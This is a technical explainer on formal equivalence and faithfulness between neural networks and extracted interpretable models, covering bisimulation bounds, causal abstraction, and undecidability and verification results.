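γ is the discount factor. K is computed from the small model and is at most its largest reward, ignoring sign, divided by 1 − γ. At each step, the model can get the reward wrong by L_R on average, and a wrong move can change later rewards by up to K. Dividing by 1 − γ adds these errors up over all future steps. For the discounted probability of reaching a labelled set of states, such as crashes, the bound is simpler:

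γ·L_P/(1 − γ)

The same losses also bound the average bisimulation distance between real states and their latent versions.

### Estimating the losses from samples

Measuring L_P directly would require many next states from exactly the same real state, and a run in a continuous environment rarely returns to exactly the same state. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate an upper limit on it. At each step of a run, they look up the probability that the small model gave to the latent state that actually came next, and subtract it from 1. The average of these numbers estimates the upper limit. To get both losses within e of their correct averages, with a chance of failure of at most p, they need

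T ≥ ln(4/p)/(2e²)

steps. With e = 0.01 and p = 0.005, the values in their experiments, this is about 33,400 steps. The result is a probably approximately correct guarantee that needs no knowledge of the environment's equations. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent samples. Consecutive steps of one run are related, so a reliable estimate may need more steps or many separate runs.

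The upper limit can be far too high when the environment is random. Suppose one latent state leads to two others with probability 0.5 each, and the model matches these probabilities exactly. The true transition loss is 0, but the estimate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 whichever state comes next.

### Two versions and their results

The 2021 version uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. Its training objective replaces the transition loss with a related quantity, so lowering the objective does not guarantee a lower transition loss. The autoencoder also tended to map nearly all real states to one or two latent states, and preventing this took several extra training techniques.

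Another weakness was that the model predicted each bit of the next latent state separately. If a run ends at a goal half the time and in an unsafe state half the time, but never both, predicting the two bits separately gives a 25% chance of both and a 25% chance of neither. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) predicts each bit from the earlier ones and builds the local losses into the objective. This version distilled policies up to ten times faster.

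Both versions were tested on five standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The distilled policies generally earned about the same total reward as the originals, and some from the Wasserstein version earned more. In the variational version, most transition losses ended between 0.2 and 0.6. The table gives the results for the Wasserstein version, including the bound on the probability of a crash or failure, calculated from the transition loss for γ = 0.99.

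| Environment | Latent states | Reward loss | Transition loss | Bound on error in failure probability | Measured value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 39.6 | 3.71 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.38 | 37.9 | 2.84 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.65 | 64.3 | 2.22 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 13.0 | 0.04 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.54 | 53.4 | 4.33 |

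Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so none of the five bounds rules out any value. For CartPole, the small model gives a discounted failure probability of 3.2%, but under the bound the real probability could be anything from 0 to 100%. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would require a transition loss of about 0.001, which is 130 times smaller than the lowest in the table.

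The last column compares the value of the starting state in the environment with its value in the small model. The gaps between these values suggest that the models may be better than the bounds can show, especially for LunarLander. But each gap measures only one quantity from one starting state and does not bound the error for other events.

The bounds are also averages over the states the policy visits. For two real states that share a latent state, the bound on the distance between them is multiplied by 1/q₁ + 1/q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of time the policy spends in each. If each share is 1%, the factor is 200. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rarely visited states, which may include the dangerous ones.

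### The distilled policy and the original network

The bounds compare the environment with the small model while the *distilled* policy runs in both. Even a tight bound would not show whether the distilled policy chooses the same actions as the original network, which is the comparison that matters most for explaining the original controller. Delgrange and colleagues state that the guarantees are valid only for the distilled policy, and that losses measured while the original policy runs are not enough to obtain them.

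The Wasserstein training objective penalises the distance between the long-run behaviour of the original policy and that of the distilled policy in the small model. But the certified bounds do not include this distance, and even if it were small on average, the policies could still choose different actions in rare states. The other evidence is that the two policies earn similar total rewards, but policies that act differently could also do so.

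By design, the distilled policy treats all real states with the same latent state alike, while the original may react to tiny differences between them. Delgrange and colleagues regard this as a benefit because it can remove some of the original's sensitivity to noise. They also found that policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, were laborious to distil. The smoothing helps anyone who deploys the distilled policy in place of the original, but it can hide the original's faults. For example, the original might brake too late in a few odd positions where the distilled policy brakes on time. A proof that the distilled policy is safe would then be correct, but it would not apply to the original.

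Explaining the original policy therefore requires a second test that compares it with the distilled policy in the same environment. Random runs of the original could show, with a stated confidence, how often the distilled policy would have acted differently. A bound on the largest difference in actions would be stronger, because the closed-loop bounds of Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar could convert it into a bound on how far the two policies' runs diverge. But the bound on actions may be large when actions are continuous, since the original's action can vary across a group of states where the distilled policy has only one rule.

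## Does equal behaviour make a model interpretable or show how the network works?

Every network is bisimilar to itself, so a model can pass the test without being readable. An exact copy of a network with a million weights would pass, but it would be as hard to understand as the original. An extracted model has to be readable for some other reason, such as having a few states that a person can name. Passing the test also doesn't show that the model reaches its outputs in the same way as the network. How the network reaches its outputs matters to anyone who plans to edit or compress it, because the same change can affect two networks with identical outputs very differently.

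### Many models behind one behaviour

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies the simulated worlds in which developers test an AI agent before releasing it. The agent interacts with the simulation only by sending actions and receiving outcomes. If two simulations give every sequence of outcomes the same probability after the same actions, no agent, however capable, can tell them apart. Developers can therefore choose any simulation with the right behaviour.

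In an example from Rosas and colleagues, a robot handles a deck of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. A simulation could track the exact order of the cards, which has about 6 billion possibilities, or only what the robot has seen since the last shuffle. Rosas and colleagues suggest that counting the red and black cards seen is enough, which would take roughly 13² states. This works for one pass through the deck, but then the cards repeat in the same order, so an exact model has to track the order of the colours, which still takes at most 16,383 states.

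A *reduction* maps the states of one simulation onto those of a smaller one without changing the probabilities of outcomes or of moves between the merged states. Rosas and colleagues prove that a map is a reduction exactly when the states it merges are related by a bisimulation, so building a quotient is the only way to shrink a model by merging states without changing its behaviour in this sense.

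Their printed definition of bisimulation needs a small correction. It compares the probabilities of outputs and of next classes separately, but their joint probabilities have to match. Suppose state s either outputs 0 and moves to class C or outputs 1 and moves to class D, with probability 0.5 each. State t either outputs 0 and moves to D or outputs 1 and moves to C, also with probability 0.5 each. Both states output 0 half the time and enter C half the time, so they pass the printed test. But if C always outputs 0 next and D always outputs 1, s produces 00 or 11 while t produces 01 or 10.

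### Fewer states and negative probabilities

Merging bisimilar states may not produce the smallest model. For example, suppose a machine shows either heads forever or tails forever. From its starting state, it shows heads and moves to state H with probability 0.5, or otherwise shows tails and moves to state T. It always shows heads from H and tails from T. No two of these three states are bisimilar, so none can be merged. But a machine that has only H and T, and starts in one of them with equal probability, produces the same output. The starting state is redundant because its predictions are the average of the predictions from H and T, but merging can only remove a state whose predictions are identical to another state's.

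Some models can shrink further only if their "probabilities" can be negative. Suppose a device stores two bits. A user can set them to any combination and then read one of them, which resets both to 0. An ordinary model needs four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, because each setting gives a different pair of certain answers. But we can drop 11 and describe it by giving the other three states these weights:

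11 = 01 + 10 − 00

The weights add up to 1. The chance that the first bit is 1 is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the same sum for the second bit is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the formula gives the right answers. But nobody can run this model step by step, because there is no way to pick a state with probability −1. The model is also harder to understand than the description "both bits are 1".

Rosas and colleagues describe algorithms that find the smallest model of this generalised kind, but they know of no general algorithm that builds the smallest ordinary one. Allowing a tolerance when merging would change the behaviour, so it would not solve the problem.

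### The ε-transducer

A model is *predictive* if its state contains no information about the future beyond what the past gives. Among predictive models, there is a unique smallest one. The two-state heads-or-tails machine is not predictive, because its starting state fixes a result that nobody has seen yet.

To build the smallest predictive model, we give two histories h and h′ the same state exactly when

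P(outcomes | h, actions) = P(outcomes | h′, actions)

for every finite sequence of future actions and outcomes. The result is the *ε-transducer*. A transducer is a machine that turns inputs into outputs, and the ε is only part of the name. It is not a tolerance, and histories merge only if their predictions are exactly equal. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging all bisimilar states of any predictive model leads to this same machine, apart from the names of the states. The heads-or-tails machine's ε-transducer is the version with three states.

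An ε-transducer can be much larger than other models with the same behaviour. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.4 or 0.6, and nobody knows which. A model with two hidden states, one for each kind of coin, generates flips with the right probabilities. The ε-transducer needs infinitely many states, because each value of the number of heads so far minus the number of tails gives a different prediction for the next flip. But this one number describes every state, so the number of states is a poor measure of readability.

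Models with the same behaviour can also suit different kinds of analysis. To find out what led to an accident, an investigator may want to run a model backwards. Rosas and colleagues show that this works only if, given the next state, the probabilities for the previous state depend on no action except the one at that step. The card robot's shuffle breaks this condition. If its two actions were moving the top card to the bottom and moving the bottom card to the top, each would undo the other and the model could run in reverse.

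### From environments to sequence predictors

The mathematics applies to anything that turns inputs into outputs. For a recurrent network, the symbols it reads correspond to the agent's actions, and the labels it produces correspond to the outcomes. The network computes its hidden state from the symbols so far, so it is a predictive model of its own behaviour. Merging its bisimilar hidden states therefore gives its ε-transducer. If the network accepts or rejects strings, this is the smallest deterministic automaton for its language, which is the automaton L* is designed to extract. No ordinary model with random transitions can reproduce the network's behaviour with fewer states, although a model with negative weights sometimes can, as the two-bit device shows.

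A network that generates random text is different. If it has learned to imitate flips of the unknown coin, the two-state model with a hidden coin may be the easiest explanation of its output. But the network has no access to any hidden coin. At most it can track how likely each kind of coin is, given the flips so far. Rosas and colleagues cite earlier work that found such probabilities represented geometrically inside transformers.

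Bisimulation was not designed to help people read an extracted model. Swapping the labels "odd" and "even" on an automaton's internal states without changing its outputs does not affect bisimilarity, but it would mislead a reader. The smallest exact model may also be too big to understand, as with the automata of more than a hundred states that researchers have extracted from small recurrent networks.

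### Equal outputs always give a bisimulation

Once we know that a deterministic network and a deterministic automaton produce equal outputs, a bisimulation between them adds no evidence that the network contains the automaton's states.

Deterministic systems with equal outputs on every sequence are bisimilar, and we can define a bisimulation without knowing how either system works internally. For every sequence, including the empty one, we pair the states that the two systems reach after reading it. The states in each pair have the same output, and if both systems read the same next symbol, they reach states that are also paired.

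A bisimulation between the network and the extracted model does not show which quantities the network tracks. For example, a network that counts 1s modulo 4 but outputs only "odd" or "even" is bisimilar to the two-state parity machine, although it keeps more information. The rule that sorts its hidden states into "odd" and "even" can also be extremely complicated. If a simple rule works, such as checking whether one number in the hidden state is positive, the rule's simplicity, rather than the bisimulation, is evidence about how the network works.

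The pairing also leaves out every hidden state that no input reaches. For example, two tiny networks could each keep one number h in memory, start at 0, and display "odd" whenever h is above 0.5. On reading a symbol x, which is 0 or 1, they update h as follows:

- Network A: h′ = |h − x|
- Network B: h′ = (h − x)²

As long as h is 0 or 1, both formulas give the same result, so the networks agree on every sequence. Suppose somebody stores the memory less precisely and 1 becomes 1.01. After ten 0s, A still holds 1.01, but B has squared its number ten times and holds about 26,600. If the next symbol is 1, A correctly displays "even" and B displays "odd", a difference that cannot be predicted from the automaton they share.

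In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's internal values, layer by layer.

### Swapping values between two runs

*Causal abstraction* tests for the second kind of faithfulness by changing values inside the network. Researchers propose a readable algorithm and match each of its variables to a group of neurons. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the effects match. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes the aim as two processes that unfold in the same way under any intervention. The definition in *The Non-Linear Representation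 Dilemma* (2025) also requires every state of the algorithm to correspond to some state of the network, so the algorithm cannot contain unused parts.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate this with a puzzle about four shapes. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two also match, or if neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm computes three things:

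1. Y₁: are the first two shapes the same?
2. Y₂: are the last two shapes the same?
3. The answer: are Y₁ and Y₂ equal?

They built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm, with four neurons for Y₁ and four for Y₂. An *interchange intervention* tests the match by copying values from one run into another:

1. Run the network on triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Y₁ is true and Y₂ is false, so the answer is "false".
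2. Run it on square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Here Y₁ is false.
3. Repeat the first run, but overwrite the four Y₁ neurons with their values from the second run.

In the algorithm, Y₁ and Y₂ are now both false, so the answer changes to "true", and the network should give the same answer. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which allow 6,561 swaps of Y₁ alone and 531,441 swaps of both variables from separate runs. A network that had memorised the 81 answers would pass any test of its outputs, but it might have no group of neurons that could pass the swap tests.

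A swap is informative only if it replaces only part of the network's state. If a researcher copies the whole hidden state of a recurrent network from one run into another, the network continues as it would have after processing the other text. Equal outputs already guarantee that a matching automaton would do the same. Replacing a whole layer of a feedforward network is also uninformative, because the network then produces the other run's output.

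Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which one neuron holds 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂ and another holds −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, so copying either neuron would alter both variables. The two neurons store x₁ and x₂ on axes rotated by 20 degrees, so a researcher can undo the rotation, swap one variable and reapply the rotation. For a network trained on the shapes puzzle, a learned rotation made the obvious algorithm a valid abstraction.

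Flexible translations make matches easier to find but weaker as evidence. If a layer assigns different values to every input, a complicated enough rule could read almost any property of the input from that layer. *Parasite Features* (2026) distinguishes strict translations, in which a set of neurons carries each variable, from looser ones, in which the network can encode a variable less directly.

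Interchange interventions also do not cover every possible change. Geiger and colleagues translate only values that some input produces in the matched neurons. No swap would put 1.01 into the memory of either parity network, so this test would not reveal the difference between them.

### Degrees of faithfulness

An exact causal abstraction either holds or fails, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version. It depends on how one measures the difference between two results, how often one tests each intervention, and how one summarises the differences. The summary can be an average or the worst case. A limit on the worst case resembles the tolerance of an approximate bisimulation, but it covers changes inside the network as well as ordinary inputs.

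The most common score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If both runs use the same input, the swap changes nothing and the score is ordinary fidelity. If many of the swaps are of this kind, or are between inputs with the same value of the variable, the score can be high even though the swaps test little.

### Checking each step of an explanation

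Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that interchange intervention accuracy compares only the final outputs and never checks the internal values directly. They divide the network and its explanation into the same number of steps. One function, α, translates the network's internal values into the explanation's symbols, and another, γ, translates back. They then set four conditions, or axioms:

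1. **Prefix equivalence.** If the explanation runs from the beginning to any step, its symbols match the translated values in the network at that point.
2. **Component equivalence.** If a single step of the explanation starts from the network's own translated values, its result matches the network's next values.
3. **Prefix replaceability.** Replacing everything up to a given step with the explanation leaves the network's final output unchanged.
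4. **Component replaceability.** Replacing a single step leaves the final output unchanged.

Each condition must hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, where ε is an error rate. The second condition resembles the rule that matching states must make matching moves, but it can fail on some inputs. Errors can therefore build up from step to step, which is why the first and third conditions test longer sequences of steps.

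Palumbo and colleagues applied the test to a small transformer that classifies logical formulas by whether they can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₂", and up to five variables. In their explanation, the first block lists the clauses, 34 neurons in the second block test different combinations of true and false, and the network outputs "yes" if any of these neurons is active. They described what activates each neuron in two ways. One version uses decision trees, and the simpler one lists combinations, any of which is enough to activate the neuron. The table gives upper limits on the error rates, with 95% confidence.

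| Version | Wrong pattern across the 34 neurons | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |

The simpler version predicts the network's answers better but its internal state worse, so choosing between the two versions by fidelity alone would select the one that describes the neurons less accurately.

Their other case is a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Earlier researchers had explained that the network represents each number by sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines them using trigonometric identities, and picks the answer at which these waves line up best. These quantities are continuous, so an exact comparison requires a rule for when two values count as equal. For the middle step, Palumbo and colleagues counted values as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. The explanation then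 matched perfectly on the test data, which gave an upper limit of 0.0335% on the error rate. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error rate was 100%.

The first rule groups internal values by their consequences, as a quotient does with states. A perfect score under this rule means that any differences between the explanation's values and the network's do not affect the answer, but the explanation's values may still be wrong. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this grouping limits how well the test can check internal behaviour.

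### Different algorithms with nearly the same answers

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm, without first working out what that algorithm is. They make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect how it does the task. They then check whether a network's internal values are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear formula converts one set of values into the other. The score is 1 if the variant is closer about half the time, as should happen when the algorithms are the same, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

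They tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so it would be hard to tell from their outputs which algorithm each one used. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group, meaning the variant was closer about 79% of the time, and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

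On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, similarity scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

The method could help when the extracted model is itself a small network. If the small and large networks score highly, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one. The method would be hard to use for a decision tree, which has no comparable internal values. To use it, researchers also need to know which parts of a network matter for the task, and finding them is itself substantial interpretability work.

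### Gentle and severe changes

A score for causal faithfulness depends on which changes the researcher tries. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) attaches confidence limits to such scores and requires the researcher to state the inputs and changes they cover. The limits remain valid even if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good enough.

Asiaee tested this on a network that classifies handwritten digits, using smaller versions that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each test ran both networks on a pair of images, swapped each kept neuron's value between the two runs with probability p, and compared the digits the two networks predicted.

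| How the layer was reduced | Agreement, p = 0.1 | Agreement, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the neurons that vary least | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merging neurons with linear formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Removing neurons at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With p = 0.1, 64 tests were enough to certify with 95% confidence that the first method's agreement was at least 90%, while a simpler formula required 1,141. With p = 0.5, none of the reduced networks could be certified at that level. How much this counts against them is debatable, because swapping half the neurons produces combinations that may not arise from any real image. Since the result depends on p, a claim that a reduced network is "99% faithful" means little unless the value of p is given.

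The certificate also covers only an average. Asiaee points out that it reliably measures a chosen score but does not show whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

### Agreement on answers and on reasons

Researchers often cannot look inside commercial language models, so they study open ones and hope the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works for 11 models. In one task, the models answered yes-or-no questions about a short passage. For each pair of models, the researchers compared the log-odds of "yes" over "no" (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities). They then deleted one sentence at a time from the passage and compared how much each deletion changed the log-odds. This second comparison, called *attribution fidelity*, measures whether two models rely on the same parts of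 the text.

For five open models, they could also compare internal measurements. One was attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the text. Another was alignment, how directly a deletion pushed the model's internal values towards "yes" or "no". The figures are medians of r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a linear formula can predict from the other's.

| Comparison | Models | Median r² |
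|---|---|---|
| Answers | All 11 | 0.718 |
| Effects of deleting sentences | All 11 | 0.451 |
| Average attention | 5 open | 0.904 |
| Alignment | 5 open | 0.201 |

Two models could give similar answers, or have similar internal measurements, and still rely on different sentences. Attention was nearly the same across models, but one model's average attention predicted almost none of the variation in another's deletion effects (median r² of 0.002).

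Part of the gap between answers and deletions comes from scoring questions whose correct answer was "yes" together with those whose correct answer was "no". Models agree on many answers simply because they can tell the two kinds apart. Among the "yes" questions, the medians were 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for deletions, and among the "no" questions they were 0.407 and 0.429. When both models answered correctly, agreement was higher on deletions than on answers.

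These were separately trained language models, so the figures do not measure how an extracted model would perform. They are also consistent with an exact match being useful. A passage with a sentence removed is still an input, so if two models have equal log-odds on every input, deleting a sentence has the same effect on both. If their log-odds always differ by at most ε, the effects differ by at most 2ε. But a model can score well on complete passages without being close to the other model on shortened ones. If an extracted model is meant to show which parts of an input matter, its input domain should therefore include shortened inputs. Researchers can test the match on those inputs without looking inside the predictor.

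### When behaviour is enough

Some safety claims don't depend on how the network works. If an extracted model matches a collision-avoidance network on every input in a stated domain, a proof that the model never gives a certain piece of advice on those inputs also holds for the network, whatever happens in its hidden layers. Likewise, tests of an agent in a simulation are valid if the simulation behaves like the real world, even if it works in a completely different way. Requiring the mechanisms to match in these cases would rule out good models for no benefit.

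If researchers have checked the match only on a sample of inputs, studying the network's mechanism may reveal exceptions that the sample missed. For example, a neuron might switch on only for one unusual phrase and reverse the network's decision. Random tests would probably never include that phrase, but a researcher who traced what the neuron responds to could find the phrase and test it.

A model that matches only the network's original outputs gives no grounds for predicting what will happen if an engineer removes neurons, retrains the network on new data, or pushes its internal values in some direction to alter its answers. A causal abstraction can predict the effects of the kinds of changes that researchers have tested, and perhaps of similar ones. Even swapping internal values between ordinary runs would not show which of the two parity networks can safely store its memory less precisely.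 To find out, an engineer would have to examine the update formulas or try values such as 1.01.

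## Why is formal equivalence hard to reach for large non-linear models?

Deciding whether two ReLU networks without memory are equivalent is coNP-complete, though an algorithm can always settle the question in principle. For some idealised sequence models, no algorithm can decide equivalence in every case. Large text and image models also have too many possible inputs to check, and the smallest automaton that matches one exactly may have too many states to read. It may also be unclear which inputs the two models should agree on, or how to measure a difference between their outputs. There are ways round each obstacle, but they either weaken the claim of equivalence or require a lot of computation to check it.

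### Networks that can run any program

In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every language model built from a recurrent ReLU network and every probabilistic automaton, whether the two give every text the same probability. Such a language model computes a text's probability by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive symbol and to ending the text after the last one.

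The proof uses an older result that a recurrent network with unlimited numerical precision can run any computer program. Unlimited precision lets one neuron store a string of bits as the digits of a single number. For instance, in base 4, using the digit 3 for a 1 and the digit 1 for a 0, the string 101 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or about 0.859. Two such neurons can serve as the program's memory. A third, called the halting neuron, stays at 0 while the program runs and switches to 1 if the program stops.

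1. Take any program and build a network that runs it while reading a text. The only symbol is "a".
2. Use the halting neuron's value as the score for continuing with another "a", and fix the score for ending the text at 0.
3. While the program runs, both scores are 0, so the network continues or ends with probability 1/2 each. A text of n a's therefore has probability 1/2^(n+1).
4. Compare the network with a one-state automaton that always continues or ends with probability 1/2.
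5. If the program ever stops, the network's probability of continuing changes from 1/2 to 2/3, and the two models differ.

The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the program runs forever. Deciding this for every program is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. A simpler extracted model would not help, because this one already has only one state.

If two models differ, trying texts in order of length will eventually reveal a difference. There is no general method for showing that two models are equivalent, although a proof may exist for a particular network. No algorithm can compute the distance between two models in every case either, because a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proved that equivalence between two recurrent networks is undecidable. Finding the smallest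 recurrent network that defines the same language model is also undecidable, according to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023).

Transformers have the same problem. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved that no algorithm can decide whether a transformer with two attention layers accepts at least one text, even if the transformer ignores word order. Such a transformer can count how often each symbol occurs and check whether the counts solve a polynomial equation. For a² = 2b² + 1, it could accept a text with three a's and two b's, because 9 = 8 + 1. No algorithm can tell for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. An automaton that rejects everything is equivalent to the transformer exactly when the equation has no such solution, so no algorithm can decide for every such transformer whether the two are equivalent.

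### Limits on length and precision

Limiting the length of the text makes equivalence decidable, because there are then only finitely many texts to try. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that the problem is still EXP-hard, which means that any algorithm must take exponential time in the worst case. But this result is about enormous lengths, because they measure time against the number of digits in the length limit, and ten digits are enough to write a limit of several billion symbols. Their proof again uses only one symbol, so a limit of 1,000 would leave only 1,001 texts to try.

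*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) reports a similar pattern for the problem of deciding whether a transformer accepts any text of up to n symbols. The problem is NP-complete if we measure the running time against n itself, and NEXPTIME-complete, which is much harder, if we measure it against the number of digits in n.

Marzouk and de la Higuera also examine approximate equivalence for *consistent* networks, whose probabilities over all finite texts add up to 1. They ask whether the network and the automaton give any text probabilities that differ by more than c. An algorithm can compare the two models' probabilities one text at a time until the texts it has covered account for at least 1 − c of the total probability in both models. Each remaining text then has a probability of at most c in both models, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than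 c, and the search can stop.

This approximate problem is NP-hard with a length limit, even for networks with limited precision. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the automaton and uses a two-neuron network that ignores its input. Because this automaton follows many paths at once, the proof does not show that the comparison is hard for deterministic automata, which are easier to read.

The tolerance is weak for models that write long texts. If neither model gives any single text a probability above c, they pass the test even if they write completely different things. The method also assumes that the network is consistent, which no algorithm can check in general.

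Finite precision is a more natural restriction, since every real computer has it. It makes every recurrent network a finite automaton, but usually one with far too many states for partition refinement. For example, a network that stores 100 32-bit numbers has 2^3200 possible states.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified type of transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other position. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with their size. Computer scientists have proved that this problem has no fast algorithm, which they only believe to be true of coNP-complete problems. The hard cases are transformers that count to enormous numbers, and Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types that cannot do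 this and may be easier to check.

### A distance between weighted automata

Even linear models can be hard to compare. A weighted automaton keeps a list of numbers v, one for each state. It multiplies the list by a matrix for each symbol it reads, and its output β(v) is a weighted sum of the list. Balle, Gourdeau and Panangaden (2018), in *Bisimulation Metrics for Weighted Automata*, define a distance between two such automata. We first combine them into one automaton whose output is the difference between theirs. The distance is then s(v) for its starting list v, where

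s(v) = |β(v)| + γ·max over symbols a of s(τₐv)

τₐ is the matrix for symbol a. As in the bisimulation metric for decision processes, the formula refers to itself and γ sets how much later steps count. The formula has exactly one solution if γ is small enough to offset the fastest growth that any sequence of symbols can cause in v. Writing it out step by step gives

d(A₁, A₂) = largest value, over all endless sequences of symbols, of Σ γᵗ·|f₁(t) − f₂(t)|

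where f₁(t) and f₂(t) are the two outputs after the first t symbols. The distance is zero exactly when the automata agree on every string.

Suppose there is only one symbol, and the outputs after t symbols are 0.5ᵗ and 0.4ᵗ. With γ = 0.9, the distance is 1/(1 − 0.45) − 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.26. The distance is finite for any γ below 2 because these outputs shrink quickly. With γ = 1.5, which gives later symbols more weight, the distance is 1.5.

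If the distance is d, the outputs after t symbols differ by at most d/γᵗ. With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.029 after 10 symbols but 1.9 after 50. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, they can never differ by more than 1, so the second limit gives no information.

Balle and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always decide whether such a distance exceeds a given threshold. Their proof starts from a planning problem in which an agent must choose an endless series of actions without seeing their effects. They turn this problem into an automaton in which each symbol is an action, v contains the probabilities of the possible situations, and the output is the expected reward. The distance between this automaton and one that always outputs 0 equals the best total discounted reward that any plan can approach. An algorithm that could always decide whether the distance exceeds a threshold could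 therefore also decide whether some plan's reward does, which earlier work had shown to be impossible.

For weighted automata, equality within a tolerance is undecidable, but exact equality is easy to check. Two automata with n states in total are equal if they agree on all strings shorter than n symbols, and linear algebra can establish this without trying every string.

In practice, the undecidability matters only when the distance is exactly at the threshold, because a sufficiently precise approximation settles every other case. If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the symbols after the first 65 add less than 0.01 to the distance. But even with only two symbols, there are about 3.7 × 10^19 sequences of that length to compare.

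### Too many inputs to check

For networks without memory, the number of cases also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each side of a square into ten equal parts gives 100 cells. Doing the same to a ten-dimensional cube gives 10^10 cells, and the space of 784-pixel images would need 10^784.

Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1. We divide each input's range into 10 equal parts and test both models at the centre of each resulting cell, so no point is more than 0.05 from the centre of its cell in any input. If the difference between the models' outputs changes by at most K times the largest change in any input, then the difference anywhere is at most the largest one we measured plus 0.05K. Halving that margin requires dividing each range into 20 parts, which multiplies the number of cells by 4 for two inputs and by 1,024 for ten.

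Text inputs are discrete, but there are still too many to check one by one. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and a context of 1,000 tokens has 50,000^1000, or about 10^4699, possible full-length inputs. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if a verifier can only run the model and look at its outputs, it may have to try every input, because the network and the interpretable model could differ on any input it skips.

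A verifier with access to the weights avoids this by treating whole regions of inputs together, which is how existing tools handle images with 784 pixels. Training the predictor so that its output can only change slowly as its input changes also helps, because it allows larger cells. Agarwal and colleagues object that such limits on the rate of change depend on distances between the network's internal representations of words rather than between texts. The limits also become looser with each layer, and they can prevent attention from switching sharply between parts of a text, which some tasks require.

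Researchers can also restrict the claim to small regions around chosen inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan did this for circuits in image models in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They started with the whole network and tried removing one component at a time by setting its values to zero. They kept a removal only if a verifier proved that the circuit's outputs stayed within a set tolerance of the network's for every input in the region. For comparison, they built other circuits by testing only sampled inputs.

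| Images | Time, sampling | Time, proof | Components, sampling | Components, proof | Sampled circuits that met the tolerance throughout the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

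All the circuits made with proofs met the tolerance, and on average they had at most about three more components than the sampled ones. This is good evidence that a sampled match can fail on inputs very close to those tested. But the proofs took about 2,000 to 18,000 times as long as sampling, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification tools are still too limited for the most advanced models.

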